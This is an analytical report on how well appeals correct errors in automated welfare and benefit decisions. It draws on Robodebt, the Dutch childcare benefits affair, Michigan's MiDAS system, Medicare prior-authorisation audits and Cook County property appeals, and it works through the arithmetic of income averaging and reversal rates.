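# Whether appeals still change outcomes once public benefit decisions are automated

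## How benefit decisions are automated and how they are appealed

Governments pay unemployment benefits, pensions, family payments and childcare subsidies to people who meet conditions set by law. Government agencies decide whether each person qualifies and how much to pay them. They also decide when someone has been overpaid and must return the money, and whether the overpayment was an honest mistake or fraud. Officials once made all these decisions from paper files. Software now makes many of them, or does most of the preparation for them. The legal scholar Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, identifies efficiency and restraint on public spending as a key reason for automation. Human services take up about a third of government spending in Australia, which made social security an early target for automation there, as in many other countries.

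People who disagree with a benefit decision can usually ask for a review, first inside the agency and then outside it. Governments cite this right of appeal as the safeguard against software errors.

### Where software enters a decision

Automation in a benefits agency can range from a calculator to a statistical model. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, lists the roles a system can play. It can make the decision itself, which removes the official altogether, or it can assist an official by recommending a decision, showing the relevant law, summarising or provisionally assessing a case, or helping to establish the facts.

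Data matching is part of fact-finding. The agency compares two sets of records about the same person, such as the earnings she reported when she claimed benefit and the earnings her employer reported to the tax office. A discrepancy is only a reason to ask questions, since the records may cover different periods or the employer may have made a mistake.

Fixed rules are conditions that programmers write into the system, such as reducing a payment by a set amount if income exceeds a threshold. They can calculate a pension for an official to approve, or make the decision without human review. Michigan's unemployment agency used them to make decisions without review. Its software used logic trees, and a claimant's failure to return a questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals ruling. Fixed rules are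 better suited to applying formulas than to making judgments. The Ombudsman's guide tells agencies to get legal advice before automating decisions where a statute says an official "may" do something, or requires a judgment about whether someone is a "fit and proper person".

Risk selection software picks which people the agency investigates, and staff still make the decision. The software may use fixed rules or a machine-learning score, which is a number from a statistical model trained on past cases. A high score means that a person resembles claimants who tended to have errors or fraud on their files, but it is not evidence that she did anything wrong. Selection does not change anyone's payment by itself, so there is usually nothing to appeal until an official acts on it, and by then the official knows that the system flagged the file.

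Text-generating models are the most recent form of automation. Carney notes that all levels of Australian government increasingly use tools such as ChatGPT and chatbot interfaces to deal with the public. A model that summarises a claimant's file or drafts a letter prepares a decision rather than making it, but this distinction matters less if the official reads only the summary.

In this report, an automated decision is one in which software determines someone's benefit, debt or penalty and no person judges the case, or a person does so only nominally. The definition depends on human judgment because that is what matters for an appeal. Carney similarly distinguishes systems that effectively replace human decisions from systems that aid them. Nominal judgment is included because staff involvement alone is little evidence that a person judged the case. The agency in Michigan, for example, separated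 more than 20,000 fraud cases that the computer had decided alone from about 28,000 that the computer had identified and that had "some level of staff involvement", which could mean a careful investigation or a click.

Automating benefit decisions doesn't require advanced technology. Carney thinks it is a stretch to call Australia's Robodebt scheme automated decision-making, because it took an existing data match and removed the human investigation that used to follow. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, recommends in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information* that agencies publish every type of automation they use, from simple calculators to AI.

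### How averaging creates a debt

One fixed rule, income averaging, did a great deal of damage. Many benefits depend on what a person earned in each week or fortnight, but the records an agency can get from a tax office or an employer often give one total for a much longer period. Income averaging spreads that total evenly over the shorter periods.

For example, suppose a woman earns 1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and then her job ends. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. Her tax record shows 13,000 for the year, which averages out to 500 in every one of the 26 fortnights.

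| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Earnings after averaging | Benefit claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | 1,000 | 500 | No |
| 13 fortnights out of work | 0 | 500 | Yes |

Suppose the benefit is 600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. (Real rates differ, but the calculation works the same way.) With no earnings, she was entitled to the 600 she received. With averaged earnings of 500, the software deducts half of the 400 above the threshold and calculates an entitlement of 400. She now appears to have been overpaid by 200 in each of 13 fortnights, which makes a debt of 2,600, although she owes nothing. She also appears to have hidden 6,500 in wages, which is the more dangerous result in a system that looks for fraud.

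The tax office had her income right, she had reported her fortnightly earnings correctly, and the averaged earnings still add up to 13,000. The only error is the assumption that she earned the money at a steady rate, so checking the inputs does not expose it. The rule works for people whose pay hardly varies. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it is unlikely to work for people without standard full-time hours, and least of all for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Many people on benefits have uneven earnings because they lost or found a job partway through the year.

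Australia and Michigan both used versions of this step. Australia divided tax office income into fortnights. Michigan took the income a claimant received over a quarter and spread it over each week of that quarter. vLex's text of *Cahoo v SAS Inst*, a federal court opinion, calls this method "income-spreading". A worker laid off mid-quarter would then seem to have earned wages in the weeks after the layoff, when she was claiming benefits. Australia's version led to a debt, while Michigan's could lead to a finding of fraud and an added penalty.

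### Three cases

Robodebt ran in Australia from about July 2015 to November 2019. The government averaged income data from the tax office, compared the result with what people had reported while on benefits, and raised a debt against those who did not explain the difference. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, asserted against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 paid money back. Carney, drawing on the royal commission that investigated the scheme, gives a larger count of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people.

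In the Netherlands, the Tax Authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly labelled an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. Its anti-fraud policy relied on a risk-detection algorithm that disproportionately flagged members of ethnic minorities with a second nationality. According to Bouwmeester's *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023), the authority often demanded repayments of tens of thousands of euros and imposed fines of up to 100 per cent of the supposed fraud. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

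Michigan's system is called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The state commissioned it after the 2008 financial crisis, when its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that the state auditor had also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies, automatically determined whether the claimants had committed fraud, and then began collecting the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people between October 2013 and August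 2015. The agency later reversed a large share of them.

### The ladder of appeal

Appeal systems differ between countries. The United States, for instance, holds open hearings before an agency makes a new rule, while Australia relies most heavily on tribunals that remake individual decisions afterwards. But the steps of an appeal follow a similar order in most places, and Australia's system is a clear example.

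An appeal starts with the notice of decision, the letter or online message that gives the result. It is hard to dispute a decision without knowing its basis, so under the Ombudsman's guide the notice should set out the findings of fact and the evidence for them, show that the agency had the power to make the decision, and list the ways to challenge it. Someone with an averaged debt would need to see the calculation, but an agency may leave a complex calculation out of the letter if every element is recorded in an audit trail and available on request.

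The next stage is internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its own decision. Services Australia runs the Centrelink payment service. Under its staff instructions, *First contact about a decision and the internal review process*, a dissatisfied person can have an experienced officer explain the decision or can apply for a formal review by an Authorised Review Officer, a senior official who took no part in the original decision. The formal review is free, and Services Australia (2025) aims to finish it within 49 days. The review officer considers the facts, the law and the agency's policy, and changes the decision if it is wrong.

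People can appeal a Centrelink decision to the Administrative Review Tribunal only after the agency has reviewed the decision internally. The tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, is independent and conducts merits review, deciding each case afresh on facts and law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) describes it as standing in the shoes of the original decision-maker. It can consider evidence the agency never had, and it must reach the correct decision or, where the law allows more than one, the preferable one. Most applicants have no lawyer. In the eleven months to May 2024, people brought 9,068 cases about Services Australia's decisions, and the median case took 16 weeks.

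A person who loses can ask the tribunal for a second review. Either the person or the agency can then appeal to the Federal Court, and from there to the High Court if it gives permission. In judicial review, a court has the narrower job of deciding whether a decision was lawful. If it was not, the court usually sends the matter back to the agency instead of working out the right answer itself.

In the averaging example, a tribunal could read the woman's payslips, find that she earned nothing in the 13 fortnights when she claimed, and set her debt at nil. A court would decide whether the law lets an agency establish a debt from an average. A tribunal can decide that legal question too, as Australian tribunal members did repeatedly while Robodebt was running, but its decision resolves only the case before it. A court's ruling on what the law means carries authority for all other debts that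 rest on the same rule.

Time limits for appeals vary. According to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *We can review a range of decisions made by Services Australia*, most Centrelink decisions have no appeal deadline, although a person who waits more than 13 weeks after the internal review may lose back payment. Parents claiming paid leave have 28 days, and students disputing a debt have 90. The tribunal can extend these limits if the applicant explains the delay in writing. In Michigan, the appeal period was 30 days.

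An agency that says a person owes money would ordinarily need evidence that she does. Under Robodebt, the agency put forward a discrepancy and treated it as a debt unless the recipient supplied enough information to explain it. Carney counts this reversal of the burden of proof among the scheme's illegalities, along with the averaging. The burden was heavy in practice because recipients had to account for earnings from years before. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11. Michigan's logic trees had a similar effect, since a claimant's failure to respond counted against her. In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told Michigan's agency that a fraud finding requires a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegation beforehand, and that an automated system is not allowed to make such a finding.

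Last, an appeal takes weeks or months, and the agency may collect in the meantime. Services Australia's staff can arrange for payments to continue during a formal review, but not while a person is waiting for an explanation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it. In Michigan, collection began after the 30-day appeal period. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* cites an official's testimony that the file then went to the collections team, and MiDAS automatically mailed monthly notices and began intercepting tax refunds. A claimant who had missed the original letter could first learn of the accusation when her tax refund didn't arrive.

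## What it means for an appeal to change an outcome

Agencies and tribunals often publish how many people appealed and how many won. Those numbers are a poor guide to how many wrong decisions appeals corrected, or whether the agency kept making the same mistake. Answering those questions takes several measures.

### Five measures

The appeal rate is the share of decisions that people take to a reviewer. It is hard to interpret without knowing the type of decision and the level of review. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of algorithmic property tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois, shows why the level matters. Owners there can appeal to the assessor or go directly to a separate Board of Review. Each year, about 4 per cent of the properties whose owners did not appeal to the assessor still get a reduction from the Board, and a count of appeals to the assessor would not include them.

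The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer overturns or changes. The error rate is the share of all decisions, appealed or not, that are wrong. A decision is wrong if the law, applied to the person's real circumstances, gives a different result. Appeals alone cannot reveal the error rate, because they don't re-examine decisions that nobody appeals. To estimate it, someone has to draw a random sample of all decisions and decide them again.

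The corrected share is the share of wrong decisions that someone's appeal puts right. It is the product of two probabilities:

corrected share = P(appeal, given that the decision is wrong) × P(reversal, given an appeal and a wrong decision)

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the people affected appeal. If reviewers reverse 80 per cent of those 500 decisions, they correct 400, or 4 per cent of the errors. Even if reviewers reversed all 500, they would correct only 5 per cent. Appeals would correct nine in ten errors if about 95 per cent of the people affected appealed and reviewers reversed about 95 per cent of those decisions.

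Researchers can rarely measure the share of errors that appeals correct, because errors that nobody appeals usually stay hidden. Professional tennis is an exception. From 2006 players could challenge line calls, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye recorded where each ball landed whether or not anyone challenged the call. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) used these records to count the mistakes that players let pass. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, challenges corrected 33.8 per cent of mistaken "in" calls and 21.6 per cent of mistaken "out" calls. Players got an immediate answer and very rarely ran out of challenges, so even a quick and easy appeal can leave most mistakes uncorrected. These percentages don't carry over to benefits, where an appeal takes weeks and the stakes are much higher.

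Propagation is the effect of a successful appeal on other people's decisions, past or future, made by the same rule. If the woman with the averaged debt wins and the agency stops averaging, her appeal protects people who would have received such debts later. If the agency also reopens old debts, her appeal helps people who never appealed. The corrected share does not count these effects, so it can be low even when appeals achieved a lot.

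### Why the reversal rate does not measure error

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 10 per cent of them are wrong. People appeal 5 per cent of the wrong decisions and 1 per cent of the right ones. Of the decisions appealed, reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones.

The 10,000 wrong decisions lead to 500 appeals and 400 reversals. The 90,000 right decisions lead to 900 appeals and 45 reversals. Reviewers reverse 445 of the 1,400 appealed decisions, or about 32 per cent, which is more than three times the 10 per cent error rate. The agency could also truthfully say that reviewers overturned only 0.4 per cent of its decisions, by dividing the 445 reversals by all 100,000 decisions.

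The general formula is:

reversal rate = (e × a × r + (1 − e) × b × s) ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

Here e is the error rate, a and b are the appeal rates for wrong and right decisions, and r and s are the shares of wrong and right decisions that reviewers reverse on appeal. Each row of the table below changes one number from the example and keeps the error rate at 10 per cent.

| Change from the example | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Corrected share |
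|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 445 | 32% | 4% |
| People appeal 0.2% of right decisions | 680 | 409 | 60% | 4% |
| People appeal 10% of right decisions | 9,500 | 850 | 9% | 4% |
| People appeal 20% of wrong decisions | 2,900 | 1,645 | 57% | 16% |
| Reviewers reverse 20% of wrong decisions | 1,400 | 145 | 10% | 1% |

The reversal rate ranges from 9 to 60 per cent only because the number of people who dispute correct decisions varies. In the last row it happens to match the error rate because reviewers miss most of the errors in the appeals they hear. A low reversal rate can mean that the agency decides well or that its reviewers can't detect its errors.

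The reversal rate still changes with the error rate. If the error rate in the example doubled to 20 per cent and nothing else changed, the reversal rate would rise to about 47 per cent. A sudden jump in the reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, although a new advice service or a change in the deadline could also cause one.

Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide US public health coverage, is a rare case where a reversal rate can be compared with an audited error rate. Patients need the insurer's approval before certain treatments. Clinical staff review the requests, so this is not a test of fully automated decisions, but the same measures apply. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, reports that experts reviewed a random sample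 of 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and found that 13 per cent were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that people appealed 7.5 per cent of denials in 2019 and that insurers fully or partly overturned more than 80 per cent of those. Using the reversal rate as an estimate of the error rate would therefore have given a figure about six times too high.

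The audit also gives an estimate of the corrected share. Insurers reversed about 3 in every 13 wrong denials within three months, mostly after appeals. The estimate is imprecise because these reversals made up only 3 per cent of the 250 denials sampled, or seven or eight files.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision-maker made a mistake. According to the KFF analysis, the original request may have lacked the required documents. An insurer can be right to refuse an incomplete request and right to approve it once the missing records arrive. This may have been common in 2019. If people appealed 7.5 per cent of denials and won at least 80 per cent of the time, insurers overturned about 6 per cent of all denials on appeal, roughly twice the share that the auditors found to be both wrong and reversed. Sampling error and the three-month limit could explain some of the gap.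 Successful appeals are equally hard to interpret at benefit tribunals that accept new evidence, because a payslip that the agency never saw can show that a debt is wrong without showing that an official misread the file.

The same watchdog has nevertheless treated a very high reversal rate as a warning about first decisions, in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The report covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. A summary by the long-term care association PALTmed (2026) gives the figures for June 2024: people appealed 18 per cent of denials, and insurers overturned 95 per cent of those, or 17 per cent of all denials. If each reversal corrected a real error, at least 17 per cent of denials were wrong. If the 82 per cent that nobody appealed were all wrong too, the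 error rate would be 99 per cent. The watchdog had good reason for concern, but the appeals data don't show where between those limits the error rate lies.

Comparing agencies by their reversal rates is risky for the same reason. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives more recent figures for US health insurance. Insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the marketplace plans that people buy themselves. The marketplace rate might be lower because those insurers made fewer mistakes, because their reviewers were stricter, or because their customers appealed more of the correct denials.

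### What would have happened without the appeal

The effect of an appeal is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had appealed, including in other people's cases. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the appeal, so estimating it requires evidence about why the agency acted.

If an agency's software makes 10,000 wrong decisions a year and 500 of the people affected appeal, the agency can settle all 500 cases in their favour and keep its rule. The appeals then change 500 outcomes, but the other 9,500 wrong decisions stand and the software makes another 10,000 the next year. Settling may even suit the agency. It avoids a ruling on the rule and, if each wrong decision is a debt of 2,600, as in the averaging example, it gives up 1.3 million and can still collect 24.7 million.

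Suppose another agency has the same number of errors and appeals, but contests every appeal and loses only five. Its 10,000 wrong decisions a year come from five faulty rules, each causing 2,000 errors. It loses one appeal about each rule and then corrects the rule. Its reversal rate is 1 per cent and its corrected share is 0.05 per cent, yet the five successful appeals prevent 10,000 wrong decisions the following year. Most of the people already wronged get nothing unless the agency reopens their cases, but these five appeals change far more outcomes than the 500 settlements.

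In a final hypothetical case, an agency's own checks have already found the fault, and it plans to repair the software and reopen all 10,000 cases next month. Before then, 500 people appeal. The agency concedes their appeals, then fixes the software and repays everyone else on the planned date. The appeals only brought 500 people their money a few weeks early. The formula would give a corrected share of 5 per cent, which is too high, because it works only if the wrong decisions would otherwise have stood.

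The HHS Office of Inspector General found that some insurers discovered errors and reversed denials while preparing files for its audit. The office left those reversals out of its estimates because it didn't know whether the insurers would have made them without the audit request.

An appeal can also change outcomes for other people, and the audit contains a small example. An insurer refused to pay for radiation therapy for a 74-year-old man with prostate cancer because its system had failed to recognise an existing authorisation. After the provider disputed the refusal and sent a screenshot of the authorisation, the insurer reversed its decision and reported that it had corrected the error in its system. The dispute also protected later patients if the insurer would not otherwise have found the fault.

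Appeals can influence decisions in less obvious ways too. Almog and colleagues found that tennis officials changed their calls once players could challenge them. Without challenges, officials got about 13.9 of every 100 close calls wrong. With challenges, they got about 12.5 wrong at first, and corrections reduced that to 9.0. On these raw figures, about 1.4 of the 4.9 errors avoided came from better first calls. (After controls for the type of shot and match, the improvement in first calls was too small to distinguish from chance.)

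The kind of mistake changed more clearly. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls landing less than 20 mm outside the line, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls landing just inside it. The researchers suggest that officials were avoiding mistaken "out" calls because these are more awkward to overturn. An "out" call stops play, so reversing it can lead to an argument over whether to replay the point. A benefits agency could react similarly, making fewer of the errors that people appeal and more of the errors that they accept.

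Officials also became less likely to repeat a type of mistake later in the match after a challenge had exposed it. Software that applies a fixed rule will instead keep repeating the mistake until someone changes the rule, so a ruling on appeal can change later cases only if someone with the power to change the rule learns of it.

### The argument that appeals are enough

Governments that rely on appeals to correct automated decisions need four things to be true:

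1. People with wrong decisions reach a reviewer.
2. The reviewer can see the error.
3. The ruling repairs the person's case in time.
4. The ruling changes later decisions made by the same rule.

The first two premises correspond to the two probabilities in the formula for the corrected share. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) make a related distinction between the evidence needed to start a review and the evidence needed to overturn the decision. A woman with an averaged debt might get a review by saying that she lost her job halfway through the year, but she may need payslips for each fortnight to win it. Without them, she could lose even though the debt is wrong.

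The third premise concerns whether a reversal comes in time to help. In one case from the Medicare audit, a woman with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan because her insurer at first refused it. Her doctors needed the scan to see how far the cancer had spread and choose her treatment. Her appeal succeeded and counts as a reversal in the statistics, but it did not undo the delay. A benefit claimant can likewise win back money too late to pay the rent it was meant for.

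The fourth premise can make up for weakness in the first. If an agency corrects its rule and reopens old cases after losing one appeal, a single appellant can protect everyone. If it obeys the ruling only in that case and keeps applying the rejected rule to everyone else, which lawyers call non-acquiescence, almost every wronged person has to appeal, so a low appeal rate does much more damage.

There is a serious case for relying on appeals, because reviewers spend time only on the decisions that people dispute. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that appeals also make use of what people know about errors in their own cases. The woman with the averaged debt knows when she stopped working, while an auditor would have to find out. Appeals work best when only people who received wrong decisions find it worth the trouble to appeal, since reviewers then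 see mainly errors.

A tribunal is also independent of the agency, so an appeal can expose a faulty rule that the agency's own checks might miss. The tribunal can fit its decision to the individual. Even if a system is right 99 per cent of the time, a person in the other 1 per cent still needs someone to look at her case.

The threat of an appeal may improve even decisions that nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell 2006) sets out a simple model in which a decision-maker prefers an incorrect result and people appeal only if they would gain more than the appeal costs them. Suppose the correct debt is 1,000 and an appeal costs 300 in money and effort. An official who wants to raise large debts can demand up to 1,300 without provoking an appeal, so he stops there. Nobody has to pay for a hearing, but the threat of an appeal has limited the error to 300. Random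 audits can also deter bad decisions, but only if auditors carry some out, which costs money. The possible error is smaller when appeals are cheaper, and with several levels of appeal it can grow to the sum of the costs at every level.

This result depends on conditions that benefit systems often don't meet. The official has to foresee which decisions people will appeal, and people have to know what the correct decision would be. Someone sent an averaged debt may assume the government calculated it properly. When software makes the decisions, the threat of appeal has to influence the managers who choose its rules, and they may be content to settle the few cases that arise. Shavell notes that the threat is weaker where only one side can appeal, and gives US social security as an example. Claimants challenge refusals but have no reason to challenge overly generous payments.

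Appeals also make the people harmed by errors responsible for finding them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied 65 responses to the Australian government's proposed AI ethics principles. Many respondents saw the right to contest a decision as protection against a more powerful decision-maker. Several also warned that it leaves the burden on the victim, and one pointed out that people differ in the knowledge, time and resources they have to appeal. Most respondents proposed the same internal reviews, tribunals and courts that already deal with human decisions, and few asked whether these would suit algorithmic decisions.

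An individual appeal may also fail to expose a fault visible only across many cases. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) gives discrimination as an example and suggests that audits may be better at finding it. A refused claimant who can show that her own income is wrong in the file still cannot see whether the system refuses people like her more often than others.

Lyons and colleagues conclude that the right to contest should be the last line of defence, and that governments should not use it as an excuse for careless design. They cite the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, which found that governments had resisted oversight and reform by claiming that ordinary appeals were enough to correct errors. The earlier arithmetic supports putting better design before more appeals. If appeals correct 4 per cent of 10,000 wrong decisions, 9,600 errors remain. Doubling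 the number of wronged people who appeal would still leave 9,200. If better design and testing cut the number of wrong decisions to 1,000, only 960 would remain, even with no improvement in the appeal system.

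## How many wronged people reach a reviewer

About one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal, according to Carney. He calls the calculation a world first. It was possible only because a class action produced a count of the faulty debts, which agencies rarely provide themselves.

The estimate is the number of Robodebt cases at the tribunal divided by the 794,000 debts. The cases were hard to count because the department had not tagged them. For the royal commission, staff had to read the debt files by hand and look for long runs of identical fortnightly earnings, a sign of averaging. The file of the woman in the earlier example would have shown 26 fortnights of earnings at exactly $500.

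One in 2,000 comes to about 400 cases. The debts affected 526,000 people, so if each case came from a different person, about one person in 1,300 reached the tribunal. Using the Federal Court's lower count of 433,000 people, the figure is about one in 1,100.

These figures cover only the tribunal. It was not feasible to read the internal review files by hand, so nobody knows how many people asked the agency to reconsider, how many it turned down, or how many of those then gave up. If a woman sent in her payslips and a review officer cancelled her debt, the estimate still counts that debt among the 1,999 in every 2,000 that never reached the tribunal. The share of debts corrected inside the agency could be many times 0.05 per cent. The 794,000 debts all lacked a proper legal basis, but some of the people concerned may have owed part of the money on a correct calculation and so had less reason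 to appeal.

Outsiders still can't fill the gap. Services Australia publishes no figures on how many internal reviews people request, how they end or how long they take, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*. (The council monitors Australia's system of administrative review.)

### Where people drop out

To reach the tribunal, someone with a Robodebt debt had to suspect that it was wrong, obtain a decision they could appeal, go through internal review, and then apply again outside the agency. If only 15 per cent of the people who reached each of these four steps completed it, about one in 2,000 would get to the tribunal. The 15 per cent is invented, since nobody has measured the real losses, but the example shows that several ordinary obstacles can together stop almost everyone.

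People had difficulty suspecting the error because they didn't know how the department had calculated the figure. According to Carney, some successful tribunal applicants knew by February 2017 that the debts came from a crude form of automation. Any interested Australian could know this by March 2018, more than two and a half years after the scheme began, although the details of the method stayed secret. A person who thinks an official has checked her file will look for her own mistake, but if she knows that software divided her annual income by 26, she knows what went wrong and which payslips to find.

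The Robodebt letters did not help people seek a review. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* summarises the commission's findings on them. The letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods they carried no phone number. They directed people to check tax office information and submit payslips and bank statements online. Such a letter looks like a request for paperwork and gives the recipient little reason to think it contains a decision that a tribunal could overturn. The commission also heard that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements, so some people needed the evidence to win a review before they could start one.

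A well-informed person could still get stuck, because the department avoided making decisions that anyone could appeal. Australian law allows review of a "decision", and since a High Court ruling in 1990 that has generally meant only the final outcome of a process. Carney writes that the department deliberately refused to make a final decision about a debt, and delayed it when people pressed. Without one, the department did not have to tell people about their review rights, and they could not go to the tribunal, so they had to keep arguing with the department or drop the matter. Louise Macleod, a former official of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, told the royal commission that the department appeared to be "circumventing proper administrative process", as reported in InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023).

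The narrow meaning of "decision" affects other software too. Australia uses a questionnaire-based tool, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, to sort unemployed people into levels of employment service. Carney says this sorting should arguably be open to review, because the level of help affects whether people can meet the conditions of their payments. He would not extend individual review to software that picks people for investigation, which he compares to an investigator choosing which cases to look at first.

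Internal review added two more steps. During Robodebt, the department required people to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider before they could go to an Authorised Review Officer, although the law required only the second step. Some time in 2022 it replaced the first step with an optional explanation from a subject-matter expert, but Carney expects that some people will still think it is compulsory. The Administrative Review Council also cites evidence that people received conflicting information about their rights, and that the agency refused some of them a formal review or diverted them to a less formal reassessment. A person who accepts the reassessment may believe she has used her appeal when she still needs a formal review before she can go to the tribunal.

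Britain has a similar rule. Claimants must usually ask the department to look at a decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration, before they can appeal to a tribunal. Carney cites the legal scholar Gráinne McKeever, who found that unemployed claimants who made this request in their benefit account's online "journal" could get a late reply or none at all. An unanswered request can hold up the appeal indefinitely. Carney concludes that such barriers have reduced access to tribunals in Britain, but he doesn't say by how much.

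He also draws on work by Victoria Adelmant and Jennifer Raso on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, which takes earnings data from employers through the tax office. The official who answers a claimant's query may know little about how the result was reached and may need someone else to correct it. Asking the benefits department to reconsider is of limited use if the mistake is in an employer's report.

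Delay discourages people as well. Australian law sets no deadline for finishing an internal review. Services Australia aims to finish 70 per cent of reviews within 49 days, so it can meet its target while three in ten people wait longer. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the tribunal took a median of 14 weeks to decide a case. Someone who waited 49 days for an internal review and the median time for a tribunal decision would have waited 21 weeks in total.

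Even a pause in debt recovery may not stop demands for repayment. In an account reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2022), an advocate describes a woman with an acquired brain injury who lived on a disability pension. Centrelink was supposed to pause recovery while the tribunal reviewed her debt, and had noted this on her record, but she kept getting calls demanding repayment. Staff first suggested the calls were a scam. They later admitted a computer was making them, said they could not override it, and offered to reduce the amount she had to repay.

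Macleod said that many people on benefits lacked the means to go to the tribunal or the Federal Court. Social security cases at the tribunal are free, so the obstacles there are finding time, old records and someone to help. Few people on benefits could take a case to the Federal Court without legal aid.

The effect of shame on appeals is harder to measure. The council's paper cites evidence that applicants found the appeals process intimidating and harrowing, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia avoid language that reinforces stigma and shame about receiving support. People who appeal have to discuss the accusation with several more strangers, while paying ends the matter. Neither source estimates how many people shame deterred from appealing.

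Paying can be sensible even for someone who owes nothing. Suppose the woman with the averaged debt of 2,600 would give up 500 to avoid months of collecting payslips and filling in forms. If she thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of winning, an appeal is worth 2,080 to her and she should go ahead. If the letter has led her to put her chances at 15 per cent, the appeal is worth only 390 and she should pay, even though her case is just as strong. About 381,000 people paid money back under Robodebt, roughly 950 for every case that reached the tribunal.

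People also stop partway through the appeals process. In 2020–21 the tribunal received 8,831 cases about social security payments at its first stage and changed the decision in 2,028. The other 6,800 or so people could all ask for a second review without permission, but the tribunal received only 1,332 such requests that year, about one for every five people who had been unsuccessful. It changed the decision in 27 per cent of those second reviews. The comparison is rough, since cases can run from one year into the next and people who persist probably have better cases than those who stop. Still, it would be surprising if none of the others had a case worth pursuing.

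### Who bears the burden

Researchers call these obstacles administrative burden. The term covers the effort of learning how a public programme works, complying with its demands, and coping with the stress or stigma of using it. Some researchers now add the work of getting an error corrected. The burden can be deliberate or the result of bad design. It falls hardest on people with little money, little experience of official paperwork and little confidence with officials. Many people on benefits are in that position, and a long illness or unstable housing makes the paperwork even harder.

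Administrative burden is a plausible explanation for the low number of Robodebt appeals, and Carney puts it first among three likely causes. The other two are the narrow definition of a decision and the government's manipulation of the review process. But he notes that Australian research has so far demonstrated this burden only in getting and keeping benefits, not in gaining access to appeals.

The best data on who appeals an algorithm's output come from property tax in Cook County, Illinois, rather than benefits. *Fairness Drift* covers 3.7 million annual home valuations from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed 13 per cent of them to the assessor, and about half of those appeals ended with a lower value after both stages of appeal. If one home was valued at about 2.7 times as much as another, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. Among those who appealed, the owner of the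 higher-valued home was 23 points more likely to win a reduction, and the average reduction was 3 points larger.

At the same valuation, owners in an area where all the residents were Black or Hispanic were 5.4 percentage points less likely to appeal than owners in an area with no such residents. Those who did appeal were 12.4 points less likely to have a professional agent, yet they won 7.7 points more often and got larger reductions. One explanation is that they appealed only when the valuation was obviously too high, in which case many owners probably let less obvious errors stand. The study can't confirm this because it doesn't measure over-valuation among owners who didn't appeal.

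The county's old valuation method had set the values of cheaper homes too high relative to those of expensive ones. The new algorithm roughly halved this bias in Chicago. Unequal access to appeals still affected which owners got a correction, as wealthier owners appealed more and won more. But the improvement was almost identical before and after appeals, partly because appeals lowered values by only about 1.2 per cent on average across all the homes sold.

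The inequality is probably worse among benefit claimants than among homeowners. In Cook County, 62 per cent of those who appealed had an agent, whereas most people at Australia's tribunal have no lawyer. A homeowner can also compare her valuation with the sale prices of similar houses nearby, while someone with a debt calculated from averaged income has no public figures to compare it with.

### Losing a benefit without a ruling

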